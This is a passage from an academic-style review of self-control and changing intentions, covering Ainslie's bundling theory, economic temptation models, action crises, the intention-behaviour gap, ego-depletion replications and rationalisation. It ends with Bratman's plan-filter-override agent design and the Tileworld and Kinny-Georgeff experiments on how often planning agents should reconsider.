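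Her situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When they play repeatedly, each may cooperate for fear that the other will defect in return. The discounter likewise gains 6.7 by taking the 40 today, whatever she does later, but taking it every time is worth less to her than waiting every time.

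The analogy with bargaining between people fails because a person cannot punish her past self. A woman who finds in March that she lapsed in February cannot retaliate against her February self, and has no motive to. In Ainslie's account, a loss of confidence takes the place of retaliation. A recovering alcoholic avoids a single drink because after taking it she would no longer expect to stay sober, and without that expectation she would have little reason not to get drunk.

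Bratman doubts that this gives her a reason to abstain, as Scott-Kakures explains. If she abstained yesterday in the same situation, she may infer that she will abstain today, but that is a prediction, and she is supposed to be making a decision. In Ainslie's account, lapsing today does harm because what she expects of herself is part of what motivates her. She will abstain tomorrow only if she thinks she will keep it up, and she will judge that by what she did today. Bratman's worry would be decisive if today's choice only revealed how patient she already was, since lapsing would then do no harm. But by the same reasoning, a person who expects to fail has no reason to try, so two people with the same desires and the same discount curve may behave quite differently. Ainslie accepts this and says that his theory cannot predict a unique choice from a person's prior incentives.

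Much then depends on what a person counts as a lapse. A drinker may tell herself that drinking on New Year's Eve is an exception and doesn't predict how she will drink the rest of the year. But she can say the same about her birthday, and then about Saturdays. Ainslie thinks rules survive best where there is a bright line, such as the one between some drinking and none. Dieters have no such line, because they have to eat something. Ainslie points out that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only 5 per cent of overweight dieters lose weight for the long term. The comparison is only suggestive, because hunger and smoking differ in many other ways. Scott-Kakures notes that strict rules can also make people rigid and compulsive, encourage them to deceive themselves about lapses, and make each lapse more damaging.

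It is less clear that the theory covers akrasia. Scott-Kakures observes that hyperbolic curves describe a change of preference over time, not a conflict at the moment of action. Ainslie's book treats the akratic person's better judgement as a weak personal rule, which supports her long-term interests but not enough for them to prevail. If so, when Ruth thinks on the way to the restaurant that she should be at her desk, she is trying and failing to influence herself, not reporting what she most values. People who are sure they are reporting a fact about what is best will probably not accept this.

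### Experiments on bundling

In an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001), which Ainslie describes, students chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. Kirby and Guastello first used an auction to find the smallest early sum that each student preferred to the later one. One group then made five separate choices, several days apart. Another group had to choose once, at the start, for all five occasions. A much larger proportion of this second group chose the later rewards, and the same happened with slices of pizza instead of money.

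Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested eight rats. Pressing one lever produced sugar water at once, in amounts that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. Pressing the other always produced 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions, each press produced the chosen reward three times, at six-second intervals. The rats chose the delayed reward more often in these sessions, most clearly when the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres. The effect appeared in both halves of the experiment, but the evidence was weaker in the second half (*p* = 0.03) than in the first (*p* < 0.001).

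Rats presumably do not make resolutions, so the result suggests that bundling can work through simple addition. But the pauses after rewards could also explain it. Every cycle lasted six seconds, with a pause after the reward to fill the remaining time, as in the experiment with monkeys who underestimated such pauses. A rat that overlooks the pause after its last reward will be too impatient in single trials. In a bundle, two of the three pauses come before another reward, where they are harder to overlook, so the same rat should make a smaller mistake.

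In most bundling experiments, people who decide for several occasions at once also have more money at stake, and people tend to be more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, removed this difference by keeping the totals fixed. They asked 252 people online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, either in one payment or in three or nine equal instalments. They adjusted the delay, which was also the interval between instalments, until each person found the two options about equally good. The average delay was 266 days for single payments, 443 for three instalments and 715 for nine. These figures were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts from each person's choices about single payments, but individuals varied too much for Stein and Madden to conclude that the formula is accurate. Stein, Brown and colleagues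 (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, found that bundling also made 302 smokers give more weight to delayed sums, especially losses. In that study, nine instalments had no detectably larger effect than three.

All these experiments forced people or rats to choose for a whole series. They support the arithmetic, but they don't show that people treat a free choice as a precedent. Kirby and Guastello came closer to showing this with a third group, who chose freely each time but had heard that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. This group was more patient than the group who heard nothing and less patient than the group who had to decide in advance. According to Stein and Madden, the suggestion had a significant effect for food but not for money.

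In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues repeated the three conditions with 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers, who made four choices two weeks apart and received the money they chose. Smokers waited more often when the experimenters suggested that they think of the series, and when required to decide for all four occasions at the start. Neither condition affected non-smokers. Non-smokers may already think of such choices as a series, as Hofmeyr and colleagues had predicted. The result needs replication because each condition had only about ten smokers.

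Merely mentioning future choices can have the opposite effect. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered 80 students a free film rental, expecting them to find the lowbrow films more tempting and the highbrow ones more worthwhile. Of the students who thought they were choosing once, 57.5 per cent took a lowbrow film, compared with 80 per cent of those who expected to choose again the following week. Khan and Dhar attribute the difference to students' optimism that they would choose a highbrow film next week, which made them feel less guilty about choosing a lowbrow one now. In a separate experiment, people overestimated how virtuous their future choices would be.

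This result is consistent with the bargaining account, since the students behaved like someone who takes the 40 now and plans to wait next time. But it refutes the simpler view that thinking about the future is enough to make people patient. They must also believe that their later choices will follow today's, and many people readily believe that they won't. The suggestion experiments are therefore the most important evidence for Ainslie, but they are also the smallest and least consistent.

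### Planners, dual selves and menus

Economists have mostly modelled self-control in other ways. Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981) divide a person into a planner, who cares about her whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. The planner maximises

*V*(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*_T)

where *Z*_t is the satisfaction of the doer in period *t*, and depends on what the person consumes in that period. Left alone, the first doer would spend everything she could borrow. The planner can limit what a doer may spend, or change the doer's preferences at some cost in satisfaction.

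Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2006) put a price on this control. Their long-run self cares about the same satisfactions as the short-run selves but looks further ahead. In the simplest version, it maximises the sum over all periods of

δ^*t* × {*u*(*a*_t) − γ[*m*_t − *u*(*a*_t)]}

Here *u*(*a*_t) is the satisfaction from the action the person takes in period *t*, *m*_t is the most she could have had in that period, and γ is the amount subtracted for each unit of immediate satisfaction she gives up. Suppose that on Friday dinner gives Ruth 5 and work gives her nothing, but work brings a later benefit with a present value of 8. Dinner is then worth 5 and work is worth 8 − 5γ, so she works if γ is below 0.6.

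Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do without two selves. They consider preferences over menus, where a menu is the set of options that a person will have later. On Monday Ruth chooses a menu, for example by asking her friends not to ring, and on Friday she chooses from it. The value of a menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max[*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

where *x* and *y* range over the options in *A*. The function *u* gives the value of each option if it were the only one, and *v* measures how tempting it is. On Friday she takes the option with the highest *u* + *v*. If that is not the most tempting one, the difference in *v* is her cost of self-control.

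Let *u* be 10 for work and 5 for dinner, and let *v* be 0 for work and 3 for dinner. A menu with only work is worth 10. If dinner is added, she still works, because *u* + *v* is 10 for work and 8 for dinner, but resisting the temptation lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. If the temptation of dinner rises to 6, *u* + *v* for dinner becomes 11, so she goes out. The menu is then worth 11 − 6 = 5, the same as if dinner were her only option. In both cases she would pay on Monday to take dinner off the menu.

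A single utility function can describe both Ruth's ranking on Monday and her choice on Friday if it assigns values to menus, as *U* does. No fixed values for work and dinner fit both. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, claim that, over a finite number of periods, a time-consistent model of this kind can explain everything the quasi-hyperbolic approach does, and that it also allows for self-control. However, the value of an evening at work then depends on the menu. It is 10 when Ruth has no alternative and 7 when she has to resist one.

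The model also assumes set betweenness. If one menu is at least as good as another, a menu that combines them must be no better than the first and no worse than the second. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this is too restrictive. Suppose Ruth does not know whether she will crave company or a film on Friday. If her menu is work and dinner, or work and a film, she has a fair chance of not being tempted. If the menu has all three options, she is sure to be tempted, so it is worse than either of the smaller menus. Noor and Takeoka (2009), in *Uphill Self-Control*, keep set betweenness but make each further unit of resistance harder than the last. The preferences in their model then violate independence, one of the four axioms behind expected utility.

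### Re-examining a resolution under temptation

Ainslie's main objection is that, in these models, a resolution cannot survive re-examination while the temptation is present. In some, the person has to act before the temptation arrives, or stop looking at it. In others, she overcomes it with a special kind of motivation that she does not weigh against her other motives. Ainslie takes his standard from William James, who described a person who keeps both alternatives steadily in view and feels how much she is giving up.

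He also denies that people fight temptation by using up a resource. If they did, resisting a strong temptation would always be hard, but people who are confident they won't give in often find it easy. His example is Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days and report that abstaining on the Sabbath takes little effort. And he doubts that planners and doers are different kinds of thing. A man who wants lasting friendships may have to restrain his wish for revenge on a rival, but to get his revenge he must restrain an urge to act too soon. The wish for revenge is a doer in relation to the wish for friendships and a planner in relation to the urge to act too soon.

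The objection is strongest against Thaler and Shefrin, who give the planner powers over the doer that the doer's own motives do not explain. It is weaker against Gul and Pesendorfer. On Friday, the term max *v* depends only on the menu, so it is the same whatever Ruth does. She compares *u* + *v* for work and for dinner, fully aware of both options, and repeating the comparison does not change the result. But the equation does not explain why *u* + *v* favours work on some Fridays and not on others. Similarly, one could say that smokers find cigarettes less tempting on the Sabbath, but this only restates what they report.

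The economists' models have their own advantages. They give definite predictions once someone has measured the utilities, and an observer can test them by seeing whether people will pay to have fewer options. They also apply to a temptation that comes only once, whereas Ainslie has to find a wider category for which the choice could set a precedent. He concedes that direct evidence for recursive self-prediction is hard to obtain and that the best argument for his account may be its parsimony.

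Some economists have tried to add precedents to a conventional model. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2004) assume that people remember their past cravings badly, so they infer the strength of those cravings from their past actions. A lapse therefore suggests that they will find it harder to resist in the future. Brown (2008), in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, assumes instead that giving in makes the same thing more tempting next time. When the number of choices is fixed, his agents may resist now because the choice will recur, or put off resisting because they know they will do it later anyway. A rule that changes what an agent believes about her later choices can prevent this procrastination, but it stops working if the series of choices has no end.

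The theories differ on how resisting a temptation today affects the next choice. If *u* and *v* are fixed, resisting has no effect. In a later model by Fudenberg and Levine, resisting uses up a stock of willpower that takes time to recover, so a person should be more likely to give in soon afterwards. On Ainslie's account, she should be less likely to give in, because she has more confidence in her rule. But he also allows that someone who has resisted for a while may allow herself an exception. His theory is hard to test in this way because it permits both outcomes.

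## How aims change while people decide and act

In the models of self-control so far, Ruth's beliefs and values are in place before she chooses, and her choice follows from them. But her beliefs and values also change while she decides, and during the hours or months it takes her to carry out her decision.

### Before the choice

As people approach a decision, their views of the considerations on both sides shift to favour it. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) tested whether this happens before people commit or only afterwards. Students read about a software company, Quest, that collapsed soon after an investor named Smith posted a gloomy message about it online. Quest was suing Smith for libel. The two sides disagreed on six largely unrelated points, such as whether Smith had acted out of spite and whether the Internet is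 more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

The students rated these points three times, on a scale from −5 to 5. The first time, they knew nothing of the case and read each point in a separate short story about other people. They rated the points again after reading the case, and once more after giving a verdict as judge. The students expected to do different things with the case. In the first experiment, they knew they would have to judge it, but the experimenters told them to wait until another judge had ruled on a similar case. In the second, they only had to memorise the arguments. In the third, some expected to judge, some to receive more information, and some to explain the arguments to another student.

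The table shows how much more the ratings favoured Quest among students who eventually found for Quest than among those who found for Smith.

| Experiment | Before the case | After reading it | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: postpone the verdict | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| 2: memorise | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| 3: judge, receive or explain | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Roughly three quarters or more of the shift came before the verdict. Each student's ratings also became more consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when ratings are unrelated and near 1 when they rise and fall together, rose in the first experiment from −0.25 to 0.74 and then to 0.80. Students who thought Smith was spiteful now also tended to think the Internet resembled a newspaper. Asking students, before they rated the arguments, which way they were leaning made no difference, so the shift did not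 depend on declaring a position.

These correlations could just mean that some students liked Smith and interpreted everything in his favour. An earlier experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon is better evidence that the considerations influence one another. They made one of the twelve arguments stronger or weaker, which changed students' assessments of other, almost unrelated arguments. Afterwards, students found it hard to recall their original views.

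Simon and colleagues excluded from their analysis the 17 of 341 students whose verdict went against their earlier leaning, so the experiments provide little evidence about how assessments move when a decision reverses. The students were also judging a stranger's lawsuit, not weighing their own motives. If assessments also shift to fit the favoured choice when a person's own motives conflict, then as Ruth leans towards dinner she will start to think that the deadline is less tight, that she works badly when tired, and that her friends would be hurt if she refused. She may not remember having thought otherwise on Monday. This matters for anyone who wants to explain her choice by her probabilities and utilities. If she reports them just before leaving the house, they will fit what she does rather well, partly because her leaning towards dinner produced them.

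### During the movement

People can reverse a choice after they have started to act on it. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) showed three people moving dots and asked whether the dots were drifting left or right. At most about half of the dots moved together, and the rest jumped at random. People answered by moving a handle to a target on the left or the right, and the dots vanished as soon as the handle moved. Each person completed 1,500 trials. In most, the hand went straight to a target, but in some it set off towards one target, then turned and ended at the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake.

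This is puzzling, because they saw nothing new after setting off. If they had the information to choose better, why didn't they use it at the start?

Resulaj and colleagues begin with a standard model of quick decisions. The brain adds up noisy evidence, counting evidence for "right" as positive and evidence for "left" as negative, until the total reaches either +*B* or −*B*. Whichever bound the total reaches first determines the choice. If evidence for the correct side arrives at an average rate μ, with a variance of 1 per second, the probability of choosing correctly is

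1 / (1 + e^(−2μ*B*))

and the decision takes (*B*/μ) × tanh(μ*B*) seconds on average. When μ is 1, raising *B* from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from 88 to 98 per cent, but the decision takes 1.9 seconds instead of 0.8.

Signals take time to travel from the eye to the brain and from the brain to the arm, so what a person sees in the last 300 to 400 milliseconds before she moves comes too late to affect her first choice. Resulaj and colleagues propose that the brain goes on adding up this late evidence while the hand is moving. Suppose *B* is 10 and the total has reached −10, so the hand starts to the left. If the late evidence brings the total up to a new bound, say +4, before a deadline, the hand turns right; otherwise it continues left. For all three people, the best-fitting new bound was on the other side of zero, so the balance of evidence had to reverse before they changed course. A simpler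 model, in which people followed the balance of all the evidence, predicted too many changes.

The dots' random movements, which sometimes favoured one side by chance, support this explanation. When people changed their minds, the movements just before the hand set off tended to favour the target they finally reached.

People also change their minds when they get no new evidence after the first decision. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, observed this mostly in trials where people had been slow to respond. Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021), in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, let people choose a path to a target whose parts carried different rewards, and mechanically disturbed their arms. They found that changes of mind depended on the state of the motor system. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor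 Decision Making* repeats the dots experiment with four new people and, as its title indicates, reports that effort has an influence too.

One utility function can easily describe the people who watched the dots, because they always wanted to reach the correct target and changed only their estimate of which one that was. Ruth's estimate of being late likewise changed when the funder extended the deadline. Resulaj and colleagues acknowledge that their model would need additions to explain changes of mind that come from a memory or new values.

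### Action crises

The Rubicon model, which the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer proposed in 1987, divides the pursuit of a goal into four phases. A person weighs her wishes and settles on a goal, plans how to reach it, acts, and then evaluates the result. The model compares settling on a goal to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon river, which committed him to civil war. Before she settles on a goal, she has a deliberative mindset and considers whether it is desirable and attainable. Afterwards she has an implemental mindset and thinks about when, where and how to act. Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020) apply the two mindsets to behaviour change in *Changing behavior using the model of action phases*.

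The psychologist Veronika Brandstätter studies action crises, which she and Julia Schüler define as conflicts between pursuing a goal further and giving it up, when the person has already invested a great deal and her prospects have worsened (*How self-awareness is connected to less experience of action crises*). *You have to let go sometimes* explains that such a person moves back and forth between the first two phases of the Rubicon model. A doctoral student whose experiments keep failing might spend the morning asking whether to leave and the afternoon designing the next experiment.

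Action crises are unpleasant, and researchers have linked them to procrastination and to worse results in sport and at university. *When Goal Pursuit Gets Hairy* also links them to symptoms of depression and signs of physical stress in runners. The causation may run both ways, since depressed people are more likely to doubt their goals.

During a crisis, people often come to see their goal as both less attainable and less desirable. If the student only comes to think the doctorate is less attainable, she may quit with her preferences unchanged, like the players in the shopping mall who stopped waiting for 15 cents. If she stops wanting the doctorate, her ranking of the two careers has changed. It is hard to tell from what she says which has happened, because leaning towards leaving may itself make her value the degree less.

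People in an action crisis don't always give up their goal. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. Across seven estimates covering 3,128 people, action crises correlated with giving up a goal at *r* = 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.55). People who gave up goals more readily reported less stress, anxiety and depression, but no greater well-being. Those who took up new goals reported greater well-being (*r* = 0.26). Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality because most of the studies are cross-sectional, their results vary widely, and studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

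### The gap between intention and behaviour

Exercise is the best-studied case of people not doing what they intend. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite a meta-analysis in which 46 per cent of the people who intended to exercise did not follow through. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. Intentions therefore account for about 17 per cent of the variation in behaviour, which is the square of the correlation, compared with 23 to 28 per cent in earlier meta-analyses.

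These figures do not distinguish people who changed their intention from people who kept it and still failed to act. If Ruth tells a researcher on Monday that she intends to work on Friday, and then goes out, she adds to the gap whether or not she changed her mind first. Jekauc and colleagues think that researchers have treated intentions as far too stable. In one study they cite, about half of the variation in intentions to exercise occurred within the same person over time, and in another 71 per cent did. They suggest asking people every day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, and then recording who turns up. This would show whether someone dropped the intention on Wednesday or still had it on Friday morning.

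People often do less than they intended even when they stated the intention only a day earlier. In *Positive associations between day-level physical activity and healthy eating*, people on a health course reported each day what they had done and what they intended to do the next day. They exercised less than intended on 59 per cent of days and ate less healthily than intended on 66 per cent. The average shortfall was about 10 points on a scale with a midpoint of 50, so they usually did part of what they meant to do.

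If-then plans, or implementation intentions, are the best-known remedy. Ruth might tell herself, "If my friends ring on Friday, I will say I'm busy and switch off my phone." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that such a plan links a cue to a response so strongly that the cue itself triggers the action. Ruth then has less need to decide again when the invitation comes.

Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies estimated the effect of if-then plans at 0.65 standard deviations. On that estimate, the average person with a plan does better than about 74 per cent of people without one. Newer estimates are mostly smaller. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* lists three successive meta-analyses on healthy eating, with effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26. Correcting for publication bias reduced the last of these to 0.12, though all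 three meta-analyses included plans without an if-then form. The largest analysis, of 642 comparisons across many kinds of behaviour, found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* found an effect of 0.31. The effect fell to 0.18 without the outliers, most of them small studies with very large effects, but rose to 0.52 without the studies at high risk of bias.

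If-then plans probably help, but how much is still uncertain. In the analysis of 642 comparisons, they helped most when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. They may therefore do more for someone who still wants to work on Friday but might get distracted than for someone who would rather go out by then.

### Changing activity when nothing outside changes

The psychologists John Atkinson and David Birch argued in 1970 that people will switch from one activity to another even if their surroundings stay exactly the same. Revelle (2008), in *Cues, Tendencies and Actions*, restates and modifies their theory. A person has a tendency, *T*, towards each activity, and her surroundings strengthen it with a force *F*. The tendency towards an activity that has to wait keeps growing, because a wish persists until she satisfies it. Doing the activity also uses the tendency up, in proportion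 to its strength:

activity in progress: d*T*/d*t* = *F* − *cT*

activity waiting: d*T*/d*t* = *F*

The number *c* measures how quickly an activity satisfies. In Revelle's example, eating peanuts has a lower *c* than eating chocolate cake. At each moment the person does whatever she has the strongest tendency to do.

Suppose Ruth is writing, with *T* = 10, *F* = 2 and *c* = 0.5, when it occurs to her that she could ring her sister. Her tendency to ring starts at 0, with *F* = 1. After a time *t*, her tendency to write is 4 + 6e^(−0.5*t*) and her tendency to ring is *t*. At *t* = 2 they are 6.2 and 2, and at *t* = 4 they are 4.8 and 4. They become equal at about *t* = 4.6, and Ruth picks up the phone, even though neither force has changed.

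The tendency to write levels off at *F*/*c* = 4, while the tendency to ring grows without limit. Ruth will therefore ring eventually, however weak the force to ring is. If that force were only 0.1, she would ring at *t* = 40.

Atkinson and Birch treat reluctance similarly. A force *I* against an activity builds up a resistance *N*, which changes at the rate *I* − *rN* and levels off at *I*/*r*. The person acts on the difference between tendency and resistance. If Ruth is somewhat reluctant to ring, with *I* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, she rings at about *t* = 6.2 instead of 4.6. Revelle thinks this explains why anxiety should hold people back at the start of a test but not later. A resolution that worked only by adding resistance would also eventually fail.

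There is a problem at the moment of switching. As soon as Ruth starts talking to her sister, her tendency to talk begins to fall (if talking also has a *c* of 0.5), and her tendency to write begins to rise. She should hang up at once, start writing, and immediately ring again. Atkinson and Birch avoided this by assuming that a new activity takes a while to start satisfying. Revelle instead gives the actions some inertia of their own:

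d*T*/d*t* = *sC* − *cA*

d*A*/d*t* = *eT* − *iA*

Here *C* is the strength of the cues in the surroundings and *A* is the strength of the action. The other letters stand for how strongly cues stimulate tendencies (*s*), tendencies excite actions (*e*), actions satisfy tendencies (*c*), and actions inhibit themselves and one another (*i*). When Revelle simulated three incompatible actions with constant cues, the actions occurred in turn. One had a cue half as strong as another's but lasted longer once it started, because it satisfied its tendency more slowly.

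The simulations show that the theory can produce switching, but not that people switch for this reason. Revelle reports that simple versions of his model fail to reproduce one finding, that extraverts do a greater share of the talking in larger discussion groups and introverts a smaller share. The theory also implies that motivation builds up over a series of failures, since only success satisfies it, whereas people in action crises come to doubt their goals after repeated setbacks. Atkinson and Birch could reply that the force behind a task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. If failures lower a person's estimate of *p* from 0.5 to 0.1, the force falls by nearly two thirds.

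At *t* = 4 Ruth would rather write than ring, and at *t* = 5 she would rather ring, though her options are the same and she has learned nothing new. A single utility function over whole evenings can describe this apparent preference reversal if the value of another minute of writing depends on how much she has just done. She may have wanted an evening with some of both all along, in which case she hasn't abandoned any plan.

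### Does willpower run out?

In Atkinson and Birch's theory, writing uses up only the tendency to write. According to depletion theory, however, resisting any temptation draws on a single stock of willpower, as in Fudenberg and Levine's later model. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had eaten radishes while resisting chocolate gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. Many small experiments seemed to support the theory, and in a 2010 meta-analysis the average effect was 0.62 standard deviations.

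Large replications found an ego-depletion effect close to zero. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants and found an effect of 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs et al., 2021) found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants.

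Both projects used short laboratory tasks, so people may still tire of controlling themselves over a long day. But the results undermine the main evidence that a single act of restraint noticeably weakens the next. They also fit Ainslie's doubts that willpower is a resource.

### Explaining the action afterwards

On Saturday Ruth may say that she went to dinner because she needed company. Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people often produce such explanations by working backwards from what they did. They construct beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and then adopt them.

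Cushman describes an experiment in which Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. An earlier preference for Greece can't explain this, because nobody had really chosen, whereas after an ordinary choice, a higher rating for the chosen option might only reflect a slight preference that was there from the start. Cushman also cites evidence that people are more likely to pick an object again after choosing it once, so their behavior changes as well as their description of themselves.

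Psychologists have usually explained this by the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs and desires, which they relieve by changing those beliefs and desires. Cushman accepts that the discomfort is real but asks why people evolved to feel it. He answers that instincts, habits and social norms cause much of what people do, and that these carry useful information even though they don't work by reasoning. In Fiji, for example, custom forbids pregnant women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A woman who avoids them only because others do might conclude that they are dangerous. Although the danger wasn't her original reason, it is real, and she can now work out that she shouldn't give them to her baby either.

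For this to work, people have to construct sensible reasons. Cushman compares the process to Bayesian inference, in which

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

When someone recoils from a snake, a belief that snakes bite or a belief that they shoot crossbows could explain her reaction equally well. She concludes that snakes bite because that was much more plausible to begin with.

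Cushman discusses an obvious problem with rationalisation, which is that it can turn a mistaken action into a false belief. Someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake should not conclude that the cookies are in the living room. The people who wrongly thought they had chosen Greece also had nothing to learn from their choice, since they hadn't made one. Cushman claims only that rationalisation helps on average, because most instincts, habits and norms are useful. The experiments show that choosing changes preferences, which is consistent with his view, but they don't show that the change is generally useful.

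If he is right, Ruth's explanation on Saturday is poor evidence of why she went out on Friday. She may have gone out of habit, not because she particularly needed company. Her explanation could still be a good guide to next Friday, because adopting it may lead her to value company more. Asking her on Friday before she left would not be enough either, since her view of the evening might already have shifted towards dinner by then. Inferring her aims from her conduct would also be difficult.

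## When an agent should reopen a settled decision

One reason for both people and machines to have intentions is that deliberation takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, point out that an agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps work out at every instant which of its options had the highest expected utility. A real agent needs time to calculate this, and the longer it takes, the more likely it is that something will happen in the meantime to make the answer wrong. They therefore designed an artificial agent that uses its plans to limit how much it has to think.

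### The filter and the override

The agent has beliefs, desires and a set of adopted plans, most of them partial. One part of the program proposes ways to carry out these plans, such as going to the library or a bookshop to get a book the agent intends to read today. Another part proposes options when the agent's surroundings change. A filter then discards any option that conflicts with the existing plans. The agent deliberates only about the remaining options and adds its choice to its plans.

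The filter rules out more options when an agent's plans are more detailed. For example, spending all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for a book in cash, but not with a plan simply to buy the book, because one could use a credit card.

The filter has to be much faster than deliberation, or it saves nothing. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, that it could check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. Such a simple filter makes mistakes. They call it leaky if it lets through options that conflict with the plan, and clogged if it blocks options that don't. If Ruth checked only for overlapping times, her filter would be leaky, because it would let through a party on Thursday night that left her too tired to work on Friday. It would also be clogged if it blocked a call from her sister that she could easily take during a break.

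With only a filter, the agent would keep to its plans whatever happened. The design therefore includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it conflicts with a plan. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the conflicting intention and weighs it against the option. It may well decide to keep the intention.

Cariani points out that the override must also take less effort than deliberation, and so must sometimes be wrong. If it could always tell which options would win, the agent would have no need to deliberate. The override can waste time by reopening a decision that the agent then confirms, or it can fail to reopen one that the agent would have changed. Making it more sensitive reduces the second error but increases the first. Even when reopening a decision improves it, the improvement may be too small to justify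 the time spent deliberating.

One of the two errors usually does more harm than the other. Suppose that reconsidering a plan takes ten minutes and that a better plan would save five hours. Reconsidering is then worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a better plan is above one in thirty. An agent that follows this rule may confirm most of the decisions it reopens, which would not show that it reopens too many.

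### Tileworld

Bratman and colleagues did not say which conditions should trigger the override. In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world, Tileworld, where they could test some. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a certain number of points, and holes appear and disappear over time. Pollack and Ringuette meant this as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages in an office.

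In one version, the agent deliberates by calculating a "likely value" for each hole and choosing the highest:

likely value = points / (distance from the agent to the hole + 2 × the distance from the hole to each tile it needs)

Suppose the agent is on its way to hole A, which is worth 12 points and is 4 steps away. It needs two tiles, one 3 steps from the hole and the other 1 step. The likely value is 12/(4 + 6 + 2) = 1.

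The override uses a simpler calculation. It reopens the decision if

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > *v*

where the experimenter chooses *v*. A high *v* makes the agent stick to its plans, and a *v* of minus infinity makes it deliberate about everything.

Suppose *v* is 5 and hole B appears, worth 20 points. That is 8 more than A, so the agent stops to deliberate. But B is 10 steps away and its two tiles are each 5 steps from it, so its likely value is only 20/30 = 0.67, and the agent carries on towards A. Then hole C appears, worth 10 points. It is 2 steps away, with two tiles right next to it, so its likely value is 10/6 = 1.67. The agent would switch to C if it deliberated, but it doesn't deliberate because C is worth fewer points than A.

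### How often to replan

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) dropped the override and asked only how often an agent should replan. They also simplified Tileworld by removing the tiles, so that the agent scored by walking to a hole, and by having the agent automatically know where all the holes were. They compared a cautious agent, which replanned after every step, with one that replanned after every four steps and with a bold agent, which replanned only after finishing its current plan. (Cariani thinks "stubborn" would be a better word than "bold".) They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

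When planning took as long as four steps, the bold agent did best. As planning became faster, the other two caught up with it, and in fast-changing worlds they overtook it. Kinny and Georgeff then changed the bold agent so that it also replanned if the hole it was heading for disappeared, and with this change it did best throughout.

The longer planning takes, the more frequent replanning delays an agent. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes four. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 units. The agent that replans every four steps makes three plans and arrives after 22. The cautious agent replans at every step, so it makes ten plans and arrives after 50, and the hole may have gone by then. If planning takes no time, all three arrive after 10.

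Later writers, including Cariani, often summarise these results by saying that commitment works better in a slowly changing world and constant reconsideration works better in a fast-changing one. But the cautious agent's advantage in fast-changing worlds depended on two further conditions. Planning had to take little effort, and the bold agent had to be unable to notice that the hole it was walking to had disappeared. Once it could notice this, it did not need to keep reconsidering. A vanished target is about the best trigger for an override, because it takes almost no effort to detect and always makes the plan pointless.

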